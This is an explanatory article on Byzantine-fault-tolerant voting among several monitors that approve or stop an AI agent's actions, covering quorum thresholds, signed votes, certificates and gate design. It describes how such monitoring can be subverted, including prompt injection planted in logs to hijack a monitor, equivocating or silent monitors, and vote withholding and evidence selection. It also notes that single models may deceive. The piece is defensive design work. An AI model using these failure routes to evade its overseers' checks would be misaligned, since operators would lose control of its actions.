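# Byzantine-resilient voting among monitors of an AI system

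## What a group of monitors decides and how its members can fail

Byzantine-resilient voting is a method from distributed computing that lets several components reach one decision even when some of them are broken, silent or hostile. In work on AI, a group of monitors uses it to decide whether an AI system's action may run or the system must stop. A monitor is anything that checks the system and returns a verdict, such as another AI model, a rule engine, a statistical detector or a person. A vote is a verdict that a monitor has signed and tied to one exact request. Enough votes from distinct monitors for the same verdict on the same request form a quorum certificate, or certificate for short. A trusted component, the gate, carries out the action or stops the system only when it holds a valid certificate.

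A voting scheme has n monitors, requires q votes for a certificate, and must tolerate up to f faulty monitors. A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including lying, silence and coordination with other faulty monitors. Nobody needs to know which monitors are faulty, but the guarantees no longer hold if more than f are. Computer scientists proved the core results decades ago. Work applying them to AI monitors is recent and mostly in preprints.

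### One monitor and seven

Suppose an AI operations agent has to fix a database that keeps timing out. It infers that a firewall rule is blocking traffic and asks to open the database to the public internet. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses this case to show that ordinary controls miss a change that is far out of proportion to the connection problem, because the syntax is valid and the agent has the authority to change firewall rules.

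A single monitor might catch a harmful change, but if it doesn't, there is no other check. An attacker has to fool only one model, and if the monitor goes down, the operator must either block every request or let requests through unchecked. deVadoss and Artzt (2025) make this argument against the usual practice of one monitor per system in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, though they grant that one well-built monitor is simple and catches a lot.

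The running example from here on is an invented installation in which seven monitors sit in front of the same production system. Five are language models (two from family A, two from B and one from C), one is a rule engine and one is a statistical detector. With n = 7 monitors, the group can tolerate f = 2 faulty members under the standard rule n ≥ 3f + 1, and a decision requires q = 5 votes. If neither approval nor rejection gets five votes, the request goes to a person on call.

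One reason to use a group is that several monitors should rarely make the same mistake together. If each of the seven wrongly approved 18.5% of unsafe requests, independently of the others, five or more would wrongly approve the same request in about 0.33% of cases. He and Yu measured the 18.5% rate for a single validator in a prototype that they ran on 500 scenarios modelled on cloud operations. Their full panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes and added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds. The match with the arithmetic is a coincidence, because their panel also used weights, vetoes and deliberate diversity, so voting alone does not explain the gain. They also left ambiguous scenarios out of the count, and monitors would probably struggle most with those.

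Even with a group of monitors, the gate is a single point of failure, because an attacker who controls it does not need to fool any monitor. He and Yu assume that a trusted host runs the gate and that its keys stay secret.

### Allowing an action, stopping a system

When monitors vote on permission to act, the natural default is to do nothing, so if no certificate forms, the production system stays as it was. He and Yu built their gate this way. If their control plane cannot assemble a suitable panel, it rejects or escalates the request instead of using a weaker panel. In the running example, the person on call decides. Doing nothing can also cause harm, because the blocked change may be the repair that would end an outage.

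When monitors vote on stopping a running system rather than on approving a request, missing votes let the system continue. If a stop needs five votes out of seven, and two monitors have crashed while a third overlooks the hazard, only four votes remain and the system keeps running. A designer who wants the system to halt when monitors are silent must instead have them vote on whether it may continue. For instance, the gate can require a new certificate every few minutes and halt the system when none arrives. The drawback is that crashes that would have delayed only one request can then halt the whole system.

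The two decisions therefore need not share a threshold, and each threshold involves a trade-off. deVadoss and Artzt illustrate this for alarms with five modules. If three must agree before an alarm counts, false alarms fall, but the group ignores a hazard that only one specialised module can detect. If one is enough, the operator learns of that hazard but also receives every false alarm from a malfunctioning module. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a paper on software development shared between people and AI agents, reports a test with hostile validators, which ignore their criteria and always return the same verdict. A single validator that always blocked halted work under every voting policy, because the protocol let any single block stop it. The harm from validators that always passed depended on the policy. With two of them, the rate of wrongly passed work reached 2.2% under majority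 voting and 1.2% under a quorum rule. Giving every monitor a veto protects well against missed defects but lets any one compromised monitor disable the system.

### The kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a crash. For example, the process that hosts one of the family A models dies and sends nothing more until someone restarts it. A vote can also be late, as when a family B model reaches the right verdict but its provider is overloaded and the vote arrives after the gate has closed the round (one numbered attempt to decide one request). In an omission, the monitor keeps running but some of its votes never arrive, as when the statistical detector drops every request whose logs exceed its input limit. In all three cases, the gate can detect only that a vote is missing at the deadline. The distinction matters afterwards because the remedies differ and because an omission can be selective,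 affecting only requests with long logs, for example.

Equivocation means signing two contradictory votes in the same round. For example, the rule engine, corrupted by a bad update, might send a signed approval to one copy of the gate and a signed rejection to another. Each vote looks ordinary to the copy that receives it.

A monitor can also behave in arbitrary, hostile ways. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in an application log that the family C model reads as part of its check. From then on, the model approves whatever the attacker needs and behaves correctly on everything else. He and Yu list this attack, indirect prompt injection, among the threats to their own validators. A hostile monitor may also crash on purpose, stall or equivocate, so the Byzantine category includes all the failures above, and the allowance f has to cover them together. If f = 2, one crashed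 monitor and one hijacked monitor use up the whole allowance.

Honest error is a different kind of failure. A family A model can hold the right key, receive the right request, answer on time and vote once, yet still approve a harmful request because it misreads the ticket and mistakes the production database for a test copy. He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, call this an epistemic fault and warn that "honest" here means only that the monitor complied with the protocol. Classical theory has no separate category for such faults because it assumes that every component outside the faulty set evaluates requests correctly. A cautious designer could count each mistaken monitor towards f, which He and Yu accept as sound but crude. However, nothing limits how many honest monitors can make the same mistake at once.

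### What "safety" and "liveness" mean

Distributed computing divides guarantees into two classes, safety and liveness. Safety means that no wrong or conflicting certificate forms. For example, the gate never holds one valid certificate to open the firewall and another to keep it shut for the same request in the same round. Liveness means that a correct certificate eventually forms. Safety alone is not enough, because a gate that refuses everything is safe but useless. Missing votes threaten liveness and equivocation threatens safety, while a hostile monitor may attack either.

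This "safety" is much narrower than AI safety. If five of the seven monitors approve the public firewall rule, one certificate forms and nothing conflicts with it, so this kind of safety holds even though the rule exposes the database to the public internet. The theory rules out a wrong certificate only by assuming that honest monitors judge correctly. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu explain that agreement among monitors does not make a request valid under the application's rules, and that a valid request is safe to execute only if those rules capture everything that matters.

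Liveness also assumes that honest members will agree when they receive the same input. Replicas of a deterministic program do, but honest monitors built on different language models may well not. In the running example, when two monitors are silent, a certificate needs all five of the others to agree, so one honest dissent sends the request to the person on call. Some apparent faults in the vote will therefore be ordinary disagreement.

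### The generals, signatures and time

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave the problem its name. The underlying engineering problem was a computer with redundant processors, in which one broken part sends different values to different places. Lamport later explained that he wanted a story because stories attract attention, and that the generals were Albanian until a colleague pointed out that Albanians might read the paper. He credited Shostak and Pease with the earlier algorithms.

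In the story, a commander sends an order to lieutenants who can talk only by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order he sent. With three generals, one traitor makes this impossible. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying, in which case Lieutenant 1 must attack, or the commander sent them different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who heard "retreat" must retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants can therefore end up doing opposite things. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with unsigned messages, a solution exists only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

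A digital signature is a piece of data that a monitor computes from a message with a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly produce the signature without the private key, and any change to the message is detectable. With signed messages, a lieutenant can no longer invent an order, and a commander who signs both "attack" and "retreat" gives the others proof that he is a traitor. The 1982 algorithm can then tolerate any number of traitors. A signature shows who sent a verdict and that nobody changed it, but not whether the verdict is right.

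That stronger result holds only if the generals can tell that a message is missing. Otherwise, a traitor could block the decision by saying nothing. The 1982 paper makes retreat the default when no order arrives, and it requires a known limit on delay and clocks that agree to within a known error. If μ is the longest time a working monitor needs to produce and deliver a vote, and ε is the largest difference between two clocks, then a working monitor's vote due to start at time T reaches the gate by T + μ + ε on the gate's clock. After that, the gate can treat a missing vote as unsent.

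A system with such known limits is synchronous. In a partially synchronous system, the limits hold only after some unknown moment, or in practice most of the time. Protocols for this model preserve safety throughout but may lack liveness until the network settles. An asynchronous system has no limits, so no deadline can distinguish a dead monitor from a slow one, and some protocols for it use random choices to make progress. Language models behind commercial interfaces fit the partially synchronous model best, since they usually answer within seconds but occasionally don't. Under partial synchrony, signatures no longer remove the need for n ≥ 3f + 1.

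"The Byzantine Generals Problem", the field's founding paper, requires that a few traitors be unable to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but it deliberately leaves "bad plan" undefined.

### The 2025 proposal for AI

deVadoss and Artzt, who work at a blockchain industry council and at Deutsche Bank, carried the idea over to AI in 2025. They propose to replace a single AI component with 3f + 1 modules that receive the same input, work in isolation from one another and each propose an output. A consensus layer compares the proposals, and an action runs only after a quorum has signed off. For demanding uses they recommend Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a 1999 protocol in which a leader proposes a value and the others confirm it in two further rounds of messages. A supervisor isolates or restarts a module that the others keep outvoting.

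Their argument starts from the premise that any single model can fail, or deceive, however carefully its makers train it, and that engineers in other fields have long had to work with unreliable parts. The Space Shuttle flew with four synchronised computers that voted, and a fifth that ran independently written software because a bug in the shared program could have disabled all four. They want the same diversity among AI modules, but concede that if one flaw can flip more than f modules, "the guarantee is void". They also acknowledge that tolerating one fault can take four times the computation.

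Some of the paper's claims are stronger than the theory supports. It states that a majority of correct modules guarantees agreement on a correct outcome, but in a group of seven with q = 5, four correct modules cannot form a certificate. In one of its examples, four modules classify an object as a plastic bag and outvote the one that classifies it as a person, so the car drives on, which is safe only if the four are right.

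The proposal describes an architecture but reports no implementation or experiments, so it does not measure error rates or delay, or test whether diverse models fail separately. The running example depends on handing off to a person or a safe mode when the modules cannot agree, but the proposal mentions this only as future work. Its modules are also mostly peers that produce the answer together, whereas monitors judge the output of another system.

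### Is anyone running this?

As of October 2026, no public source appears to document a system in operation in which several AI monitors cast signed votes on another AI system's actions and a gate acts only on a Byzantine-tolerant certificate. Companies may run such systems without publishing them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists Byzantine fault tolerance for AI validators as an open problem. It also found no system that provides a verifiable proof with each AI validator's decision, which is a stricter requirement than a signature.

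The closest existing examples each lack some part of a Byzantine-resilient vote among AI monitors. AskBaily's *Multi-agent quorum* describes a vote among three language models from different suppliers before irreversible steps such as signing a contract or releasing money from escrow. If the models disagree, nothing runs and the system texts a named person. This is the company's own unverified account. The system it describes has a dispatcher that scores the three answers and does not appear to use signed certificates, and the usual rule requires four voters to tolerate one faulty voter (f = 1). Deloitte says that it tested monitor, reviewer and protector agents in real lending operations, which sounds more like a division of labour than a vote. GenLayer, a blockchain company, opened a test network in June 2025 on which randomly selected validators running different models decide by majority,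 with appeals to a larger set. It described its main network as still to come, and the votes settle contracts rather than monitor an AI system.

*OpenCLAW-P2P v7.0-P2PCLAW* (2026) reports a running system in which language models judge papers written by AI agents, using a 75% vote that the paper labels Byzantine fault tolerant. The system reviews papers but does not control operations, and its record covers 14 real agents and 50 papers. Its availability figures should still concern anyone planning a panel of hosted models, because of 17 configured judge providers, many on free tiers, only 6 to 10 were consistently available. Under the n ≥ 3f + 1 rule, a group of 17 monitors can tolerate five faults, but at least seven of these providers were unreliable even without an attack.

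## Choosing the number of monitors and the votes needed

In the running example, the threshold of five votes out of seven follows from two requirements. Liveness sets an upper limit on q, because the gate must be able to decide even when the faulty monitors stay silent. Safety sets a lower limit, because two contradictory certificates must never form in the same round.

### From two requirements to n ≥ 3f + 1

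Up to f monitors may never vote, so the gate can count on only n − f votes. If a certificate needed more, the faulty monitors could block every decision by not voting. The number of votes required, q, can therefore be at most n − f, which is 5 for seven monitors and f = 2.

The lower limit on q must prevent one certificate from approving the firewall change while another rejects it in the same round. Two such certificates would hold 2q votes from only n monitors, so at least 2q − n monitors must have voted in both. An honest monitor signs only one verdict per round, so all of these monitors must be faulty. At most f monitors are faulty, so the two certificates cannot both exist if 2q − n > f. With five votes required out of seven, at least three monitors must have voted in both, but at most two can be faulty. With four votes required, the overlap could be a single monitor. If the six honest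 monitors split three against three, one faulty monitor could complete both certificates by signing both verdicts.

The largest q that satisfies liveness is n − f. Substituting this into the safety condition gives 2(n − f) − n > f, which simplifies to n > 3f. Because n and f are whole numbers, this is the same as the rule n ≥ 3f + 1.

The smallest group that can tolerate f faults has 3f + 1 monitors, so four monitors tolerate one fault, seven tolerate two and ten tolerate three. Adding an eighth monitor doesn't raise f, but it raises q from five to six, because two sets of five out of eight may share only two monitors, and both could be faulty. The general formula for q is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. This equals 2f + 1 only when n is 3f + 1. For nine monitors and f = 2, the general formula gives six votes, while 2f + 1 gives five, and two sets of five may share only one monitor.

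*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) works out such overlaps for servers that store copies of a value. One client writes the value to a quorum of servers, and another client later reads it from a different quorum. If the writer signs the value, a faulty server can withhold it or return an old version but cannot alter it unnoticed, so the two quorums need to share only one honest server. Without a signature, the reader can trust a value only if f + 1 servers return it. The overlap must then contain f + 1 honest servers as well as up to f faulty ones, or 2f + 1 in all. According to the lecture slides *Do we have a quorum?*, signed values need n ≥ 3f + 1, and unsigned values need n ≥ 4f + 1 with quorums of (n + 2f + 1)/2, rounded up. The difference matters when monitors also keep the record of past decisions, for instance when a restarted gate queries them to check whether they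 have already rejected a request. Seven monitors tolerate two faults if those records are signed but only one if they aren't.

Malkhi and Reiter also let the designer replace the number f with a list of groups that might fail together. *APBFT* (Bernhard, 2025) states the general condition that no three groups on the list may together include all the members. If the list contains every group of size f, this condition is again n > 3f.

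Each additional monitor costs more than the computing time to run it. *Do we have a quorum?* points out that although machines are cheap, making them fail independently is expensive, because each needs its own hardware, software and maintenance. It also describes a way to start with a small f and raise it when faults appear, but this requires more servers. For unsigned values, a fixed f of 3 needs 13 servers, while an f that can vary between 1 and 3 needs 17.

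### When a simple majority is enough

Some checks have one correct answer. For example, every honest monitor that reads a firewall rule correctly will return the same verdict on whether it admits traffic from every internet address. If a single gate also sends all monitors the same request, f + 1 matching votes are enough, because at least one comes from an honest monitor, which will be right on such a check. For the same reason, two contradictory certificates cannot form. The f + 1 votes must still arrive when f monitors are silent, so n − f ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 2f + 1. Seven monitors now tolerate three faults, with q = 4.

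If up to f monitors may lie, a client collecting their verdicts needs at least f + 1 matching votes before it can rely on a verdict. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2026) proves this. If f votes were enough, the liars could supply all of them, and the client couldn't distinguish them from f honest monitors reporting truthfully. The proof covers both "yes" and "no" verdicts, so f matching alarms don't establish that a hazard is real.

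Sending everyone the same request also means giving them the same evidence. Rodríguez and colleagues calculated how much sharing is necessary when each monitor starts with only part of the record and they must reconstruct the whole. Because f faulty monitors can report an event that never happened, a monitor should accept an event only if at least f + 1 monitors report it. A real event must then be seen by f + 1 non-faulty monitors, and since f of the monitors that saw it may be faulty, at least 2f + 1 must have seen it at the start. With f = 3, all seven monitors must have seen it. If the statistical detector in the running example drops requests with long logs, only six monitors see the whole record of those requests, and the group can tolerate only two faulty monitors on them.

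Chainlink, a network that supplies market prices to blockchains, shows how the selection of evidence can distort a result even when the numbers of nodes and votes are right. Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as a network of 3f + 1 nodes in which a rotating leader gathers signed prices from at least 2f + 1 of them, and the report becomes final when f + 1 nodes attest to it. The leader chooses which prices to include. A security analysis they cite found that a hostile leader could shift the reported price of the cryptocurrency Ether by up to 8.47% without leaving a trace. In a monitoring scheme, the component that selects logs for the monitors could similarly distort the result through its choice of logs.

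Many of the questions put to language models are matters of judgement on which careful reviewers may disagree, such as whether a public firewall rule is out of proportion to a database timeout. With f = 3 and q = 4, one honest monitor that approves the change can complete a certificate with three hostile ones, although the other three honest monitors reject it. To prevent this, the designer can require every certificate to include votes from more than half of the n − f honest monitors. Only q − f of a certificate's votes are sure to be honest, so the requirement is q − f > (n − f)/2. This rearranges to 2q − n > f, the same condition that prevents contradictory certificates, so n must be at least 3f + 1 even with a single gate. With q = 5 and f = 2, at least three of the five honest monitors must agree.

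The rule with q = 4 also fails if the agent can show different requests to different monitors. Suppose the gate runs as two copies for reliability. The agent asks some monitors to open the database to the office network and, in the same round, asks others to open the office network to visitors. Either change might be acceptable alone. Two honest monitors approve the database change, the other two approve the office change, and three hostile monitors sign both. Each copy of the gate then has five votes and carries out its change. Together, the changes expose the database to visitors. With q = 5 and f = 2, the two certificates would have to share an honest monitor, which signs only one request per round, so the gate could not approve both changes.

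| Situation | Monitors needed | Faults that seven tolerate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual check, one gate, same request and evidence for all | 2f + 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Signed votes, with disputed judgements or differing requests | 3f + 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Monitors keep unsigned records for others to read | 4f + 1 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring five votes is better for a panel made up mostly of language models, even when the question looks factual. With q = 4 and three hostile monitors, one mistake by an honest monitor is enough to complete a wrong certificate, while with q = 5 and two hostile monitors, three such mistakes are needed.

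### Separate thresholds for allowing and stopping

An operator may want it to be easier to stop the system than to let it act. Let a be the number of votes needed to allow and s the number needed to stop. An allow certificate and a stop certificate share at least a + s − n monitors, so they exclude each other only if a + s > n + f. In the running example, n + f is 9, so the two thresholds must add up to at least 10, as they do when both are 5. A stop threshold of 4 would require six votes to allow. A stop threshold of 3 would require all seven, and one crashed monitor could then block permission indefinitely.

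Three is the lowest stop threshold that two hostile monitors cannot reach by themselves. With s = f + 1, the condition becomes a > n − 1, so every monitor must vote to allow, whatever the size of the group. A larger group does make less extreme differences between the two thresholds possible. With ten monitors and f still 2, thresholds of eight votes to allow and five to stop cannot both be reached, and the gate can collect either number even when two monitors are silent.

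If unanimity is impractical, the designer can let both certificates form and have the gate obey the stop certificate. With a = 5 and s = 3, the only monitor in both voting groups may be hostile, so contradictory certificates are possible. The allow certificate may arrive first, though, and the gate may delete a database before the third stop vote comes in. The gate must therefore wait a fixed time before any irreversible action. Obeying the stop certificate works better for a process that the gate can halt halfway.

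Equal thresholds need no such rule, but they make real hazards hard to stop. When two of the seven monitors are silent, all five others must detect the hazard. A veto instead lets any one monitor stop the system. The table below compares the three remedies for seven monitors. It assumes, for illustration, that each honest monitor independently raises a false alarm on 5% of safe requests and detects 90% of real hazards.

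| Remedy | Votes to stop | False stops, no hostile monitors | False stops, two hostile monitors | Hazards stopped, two monitors silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thresholds | 5 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 59% |
| Stop takes precedence | 3 | 0.4% | 23% | 99% |
| Veto by any monitor | 1 | 30% | 100% | over 99.9% |

If people can quickly undo a stop and the operator can tolerate frequent false stops during an attack, precedence with three votes looks like the best of these options. A veto is reasonable for a monitor that hardly ever raises a false alarm, which may be true of the rule engine but probably not of a language model.

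The simulation in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* gives some idea of how voting rules and a veto work together. It used five validators, each 70% accurate, and replaced zero to five of them with hostile ones that passed everything, running 20,000 trials for each combination. When one pass was enough, a single hostile validator let 0.8% of bad work through. With two hostile validators, the rate first exceeded 1% under majority voting (2.2%) and under a two-thirds quorum of four out of five (1.2%). Under unanimity, it stayed below 1% with up to two hostile validators, then rose to 2.2% with three, 14.8% with four and 100% with five.

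These rates are low for validators that are wrong 30% of the time, mostly because of the veto. In this protocol a validator can pass a task, warn about it or block it, and one block halts the work regardless of the vote. The published figures fit an honest validator that blocks about 70% of bad tasks, warns about 15% and passes 15%. Without the veto, two hostile validators working alongside honest ones with those rates would get roughly 39% of bad tasks through a majority vote and about 6% through the four-out-of-five rule. A designer who copies the thresholds but leaves out the veto should therefore not expect the published error rates.

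Under the veto, a single validator that always blocks halts all work. Inaccurate validators do similar damage without any attacker. In a simulated run with three validators that were right only half the time, the any-one rule refused 52.5% of good tasks and admitted 10.5% of bad ones, while unanimity refused 87.6% and admitted 1.6%. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* defends the veto because the log records which validator caused a false block and a person can then settle the matter, whereas nobody notices a false pass. This argument is fair if false blocks are rare enough for someone to review each one. The simulation drew its verdicts at random, so it doesn't show how often real models would block good work.

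### Why two verdicts may be too few

A monitor that can vote only to allow or to stop has to guess when it lacks the information to decide. For example, the round may close after the family B model has received the change request but before the logs from the database host arrive.

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues proved in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) that this guess is sometimes unavoidable. Their verifier combines reports from several machines, and an attacker can delay or suppress those reports but cannot forge them. The verifier is sound if it never reports a violation that didn't happen and never gives an all-clear when one did. It is decisive if it never answers "unknown", and available if it always answers by the deadline. No verifier can be all three when a violation shows up only in the combined reports of two or more machines.

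The proof compares two runs. In one, an agent exports customer data from one machine and uploads it from another, and the attacker suppresses the report of the upload. In the other, the upload never happens. At the deadline the verifier holds the same evidence in both runs, so it must give the same answer in both, and either answer is wrong in one of them. The problem disappears if one machine observes the whole violation, if messages have a known maximum delay, or if the verifier can wait indefinitely. But a gate in front of a production system usually has a deadline, and an attacker who can suppress messages can break any assumed maximum delay.

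An honest monitor can vote to stop while reports are still missing if the ones it has already prove a violation, because later reports cannot undo it. It needs complete evidence to vote all-clear. Rodríguez and colleagues, whose monitors also choose among "yes", "no" and "undecided", find the same difference for a broad class of rules in which one unseen event could turn a compliant record into a violation. The gate still needs f + 1 matching votes for either verdict, because it has no way to identify the honest monitors.

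*Asynchronous Fault-Tolerant Language Decidability for Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems* (Castañeda and Rodríguez, 2025) reviews earlier work by Fraigniaud, Rajsbaum and Travers on monitors that each see a sample of a system's state and may crash, but never lie. Even without an attacker, some properties cannot be checked in this setting if each monitor can answer only true or false. Fraigniaud and colleagues assigned each property an alternation number k, roughly the number of times the right answer can flip as more samples come in, and proved that k + 1 different answers are always enough. The right answer flips, for example, when a configuration change is forbidden by itself, permitted once a matching ticket turns up, and forbidden again once the ticket is found to have been withdrawn. Later work with Bonakdarpour and Rosenblueth raised the bound to 2k + 4 for a system that moves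 from state to state but waits for each check to finish.

Castañeda and Rodríguez proved that fully asynchronous monitors cannot check a property that depends on the real-time order of events on different machines, no matter how many verdicts they can choose from. "The approval came before the change" could be such a property, and checking it requires trustworthy timestamps or some other limit on time.

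In the running example, an inconclusive vote should count towards neither certificate. A hostile monitor gains little from this option, because always answering "inconclusive" has the same effect as staying silent, and the limit q ≤ n − f already allows for f silent monitors. But f doesn't cover honest monitors that abstain. If two monitors are down and a third abstains, only four votes remain and the request goes to the person on call. An inconclusive vote is still more useful than a missing one, because the monitor can name the logs it lacks, and the gate can fetch them and open a new round.

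Kekatos and colleagues tested a protocol with an "unknown" verdict on a surveillance swarm of four platforms whose missions a language model planned. The vehicles were simulated, but the messaging software was real. The rules barred the swarm as a whole from gathering a prohibited package of intelligence, exceeding a shared emission budget, or entering a sensitive zone before authorisation. Nine violations occurred across a run without faults, a run with one lost report and a run with one jammed platform. Separate guardrails on each platform gave a false all-clear for all nine, because each platform obeyed the rules when judged by itself. A central coordinator that used whatever reports arrived gave three false all-clears, and the new protocol gave none.

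The protocol depends on two checks for missing evidence. Each platform numbers its reports, so a gap in the numbers reveals a loss, and the verifier keeps its own clock, so it can detect when a platform has stopped reporting. The protocol gave one false all-clear without the gap check in the run with the lost report, and two without the clock in the run with the jammed platform. Each platform also regularly sends its latest report number so that the verifier can detect the loss of a final report, which no later report would reveal. In a separate experiment, leaving out these messages saved 24 of every 364 bytes but produced false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

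With full reporting, the verifier in that experiment avoided false all-clears but answered "unknown" in 26 of 69 checks across the three runs. An operations team that had to review more than a third of all requests would soon look for ways to bypass the gate, although normal operation should produce fewer "unknown" verdicts, since two of the three runs contained deliberate faults. The experiment supports giving monitors a third verdict. It does not test how many votes are needed against hostile monitors, because the platforms could lose reports but not falsify them, and a single verifier made each decision.

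The same team found that uncertainty about who belongs to the group can be as harmful as missing reports. Four nodes each watched one sector. One node either left for good, leaving its sector unwatched, or kept watching while an attacker blocked its reports. A verifier that took prolonged silence to mean departure gave 24 false all-clears. One that always assumed the node was still present gave none, but it left unresolved 27 checks that it could have decided. When nodes announced arrivals and departures through the same protected channel as their reports, both problems disappeared.

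A voting gate must not reduce n merely because some monitors stop responding. Suppose a network failure leaves one copy of the gate in contact with four monitors and another copy with the other three. If each copy treats the monitors it cannot reach as departed and recalculates f and q, the first will need only three votes and the second only two, so they can issue contradictory certificates even if no monitor is hostile. If q stays fixed at five, neither copy can form a certificate until the connection returns.

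## Signing, collecting and checking votes

A threshold of five votes protects the production system only if the gate can verify that five different monitors cast them on this request in this round. Signatures make this possible, but each one protects only the data it covers.

### From request to execution

In the running example, a request goes through six steps.

1. The agent submits the exact action, such as a firewall rule with its target and parameters, together with the logs and tickets that justify it.
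2. The gate assigns a round number and computes digests of the action, the evidence and the policy in force. A digest, or hash, is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same digest.
3. The gate sends the files, their digests and the round number to all seven monitors.
4. Each monitor recomputes the digests from the files it received, reaches a verdict, signs a vote, saves it to disk and only then sends it.
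5. A collector gathers votes until five agree or the deadline passes.
6. The gate checks the votes against its own records and carries out the action if at least five valid votes approve it.

The collector can be an untrusted program. It can withhold votes, which may block a decision, but it cannot forge them. The gate's part looks like this:

```
decide(request, votes):
    if request.round is closed or used: refuse
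    expected = (digest(request.action), digest(request.evidence),
                digest(current_policy), request.round)
    approvals = empty set
    for vote in votes:
        key = registry[vote.monitor]          # the gate's own list
        if key is missing: skip this vote
        if not valid_signature(key, vote): skip this vote
        if vote.digests_and_round != expected: skip this vote
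        if too_old(vote.time): skip this vote
        if vote.verdict is APPROVE: add vote.monitor to approvals
    if size(approvals) < 5: refer to the person on call and stop
    save "round used" to disk
    execute(request.action)
```

Because `approvals` is a set, a monitor that sends its vote three times still counts once. The gate skips a bad vote instead of rejecting the whole batch, so one hostile monitor can't block every request with a broken signature. It also marks the round as used before it acts. If it crashes between these two steps, the action doesn't run and the agent must ask again. If the gate acted first, a crash before it marked the round could make the action run twice.

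### What each vote must contain

| Signed field | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Digest of the action | Monitors approve opening the database to the office network, and an attacker attaches their votes to a rule that opens it to the internet. |
| Digest of the evidence | Some monitors receive an edited log, and the certificate combines verdicts on different evidence. |
| Digest of the policy | Votes cast under relaxed maintenance rules count after the strict rules return. |
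| Round | An attacker reuses old approvals after the monitors have rejected a second attempt. |
| Monitor identity | Two registry entries share a key by mistake, and the collector counts one vote under both names. |
| Verdict | The collector changes a rejection into an approval. |
| Time | The gate cannot apply its freshness window, the limit on a vote's age. |

The round number also protects honest monitors. A monitor may reject a request because logs are missing, then approve it in the next round after receiving them. Without round numbers, those two votes would look like equivocation.

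### Certificates, and how to retry a failed round

With q = 5 and f = 2, a certificate contains at least three honest votes, and no contrary certificate can form in the same round if each honest monitor votes only once. Language models can break this rule by accident because they may answer differently when asked twice. If a monitor sends an approval but crashes before saving it, it may judge the request again after restarting and send a rejection. Each monitor must therefore save its vote before sending it and resend the saved vote after a restart.

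Even if each monitor votes only once per round, two rounds can reach conflicting decisions on the same change. Suppose the gate runs as two copies. In round 1, the first copy receives five approvals, applies the firewall change and loses its connection. The second copy has no record of the approvals or the change, so it opens round 2, in which the monitors may reject a change that is already live.

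The second copy could ask the monitors how they voted, but their answers may not show whether a certificate formed in round 1. Suppose five monitors answer, three saying that they approved and two that they rejected. Whether a certificate formed depends on whether the two silent monitors both approved.

Castro and Liskov (1999) solved this problem for replicated servers in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (PBFT) by adding a second stage of voting. If the monitors use this method, five votes for the leader's proposal form a first certificate. The monitors then sign a statement that they hold this certificate, and a copy of the gate acts only when it has such statements from five monitors. If any copy has acted, any five monitors that answer in the next round include at least three of those signers, at least one of whom is honest. That monitor can produce the certificate, which anyone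 can check, and the new leader must propose the same verdict again. If none of the five has a certificate, no copy of the gate can have acted, and the monitors can hold a new vote.

PBFT processes a numbered sequence of requests, so a new leader has to settle several at once. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, the leader re-proposes every request for which the collected reports contain a certificate and fills gaps in the sequence with empty requests. The other replicas repeat the calculation before accepting the result.

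In *HotStuff* (2018), a later protocol designed for blockchains, members send their votes to the leader, which combines n − f of them into a certificate tied to one proposal and one view (the protocol's term for a round). With seven members, a voting stage takes about 12 messages, six to the leader and six back, compared with 42 if every member writes to every other. The difference matters for a blockchain with hundreds of members, but hardly matters for seven monitors that each take seconds to produce a vote.

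HotStuff has three voting stages. A replica that receives the second-stage certificate locks onto that proposal and then votes only for proposals that build on it, unless the leader shows it a certificate from a later view. The second-stage certificate also proves that n − f replicas had received the first-stage certificate, so a new leader will find a copy in any n − f reports and can make a proposal that the locked replica will accept. The new leader therefore does not have to send every replica the full set of reports, as it does in PBFT. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) describes how replicas retry in a new view. Each replica starts a timer when it enters a view, and 2f + 1 signed requests to move on form a certificate that moves every replica to the next view.

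A group can also prove that an earlier certificate never existed. Monad, a blockchain project, documents a rule that a new leader must re-propose its predecessor's block unless 2f + 1 validators sign a statement that they don't have it. In a group of seven, at least three of the five signers are honest and cannot have voted for the block, so it received at most four votes, too few for a certificate.

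A single gate that saves every decision needs only one stage, because it can close round 1 itself before opening round 2. The extra stages become necessary when several copies of the gate can act separately. With these stages, an honest monitor that exercises judgement may have to confirm an approval it would no longer give, because the change may already be live. The monitor can still recommend a new request to undo the change.

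### Five signatures or one

A certificate can list its signatures separately or combine them. Aggregation combines several monitors' signatures into one, usually with the BLS scheme, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. In a threshold scheme, the monitors hold shares of one joint key, and any q of them can together produce a single signature.

| Form | Size for five votes | Cost | Can the gate identify the signers? |
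|---|---|---|---|
| List | 320 bytes with Ed25519, a common scheme | Five fast checks | Yes |
| Aggregate | 48 or 96 bytes, plus the names of the signers | Slower checks, and proof at registration that each monitor holds its private key | Yes |
| Threshold | One signature, whatever the size of the group | One check, but a joint key set-up that the group usually repeats when members change | Usually not |

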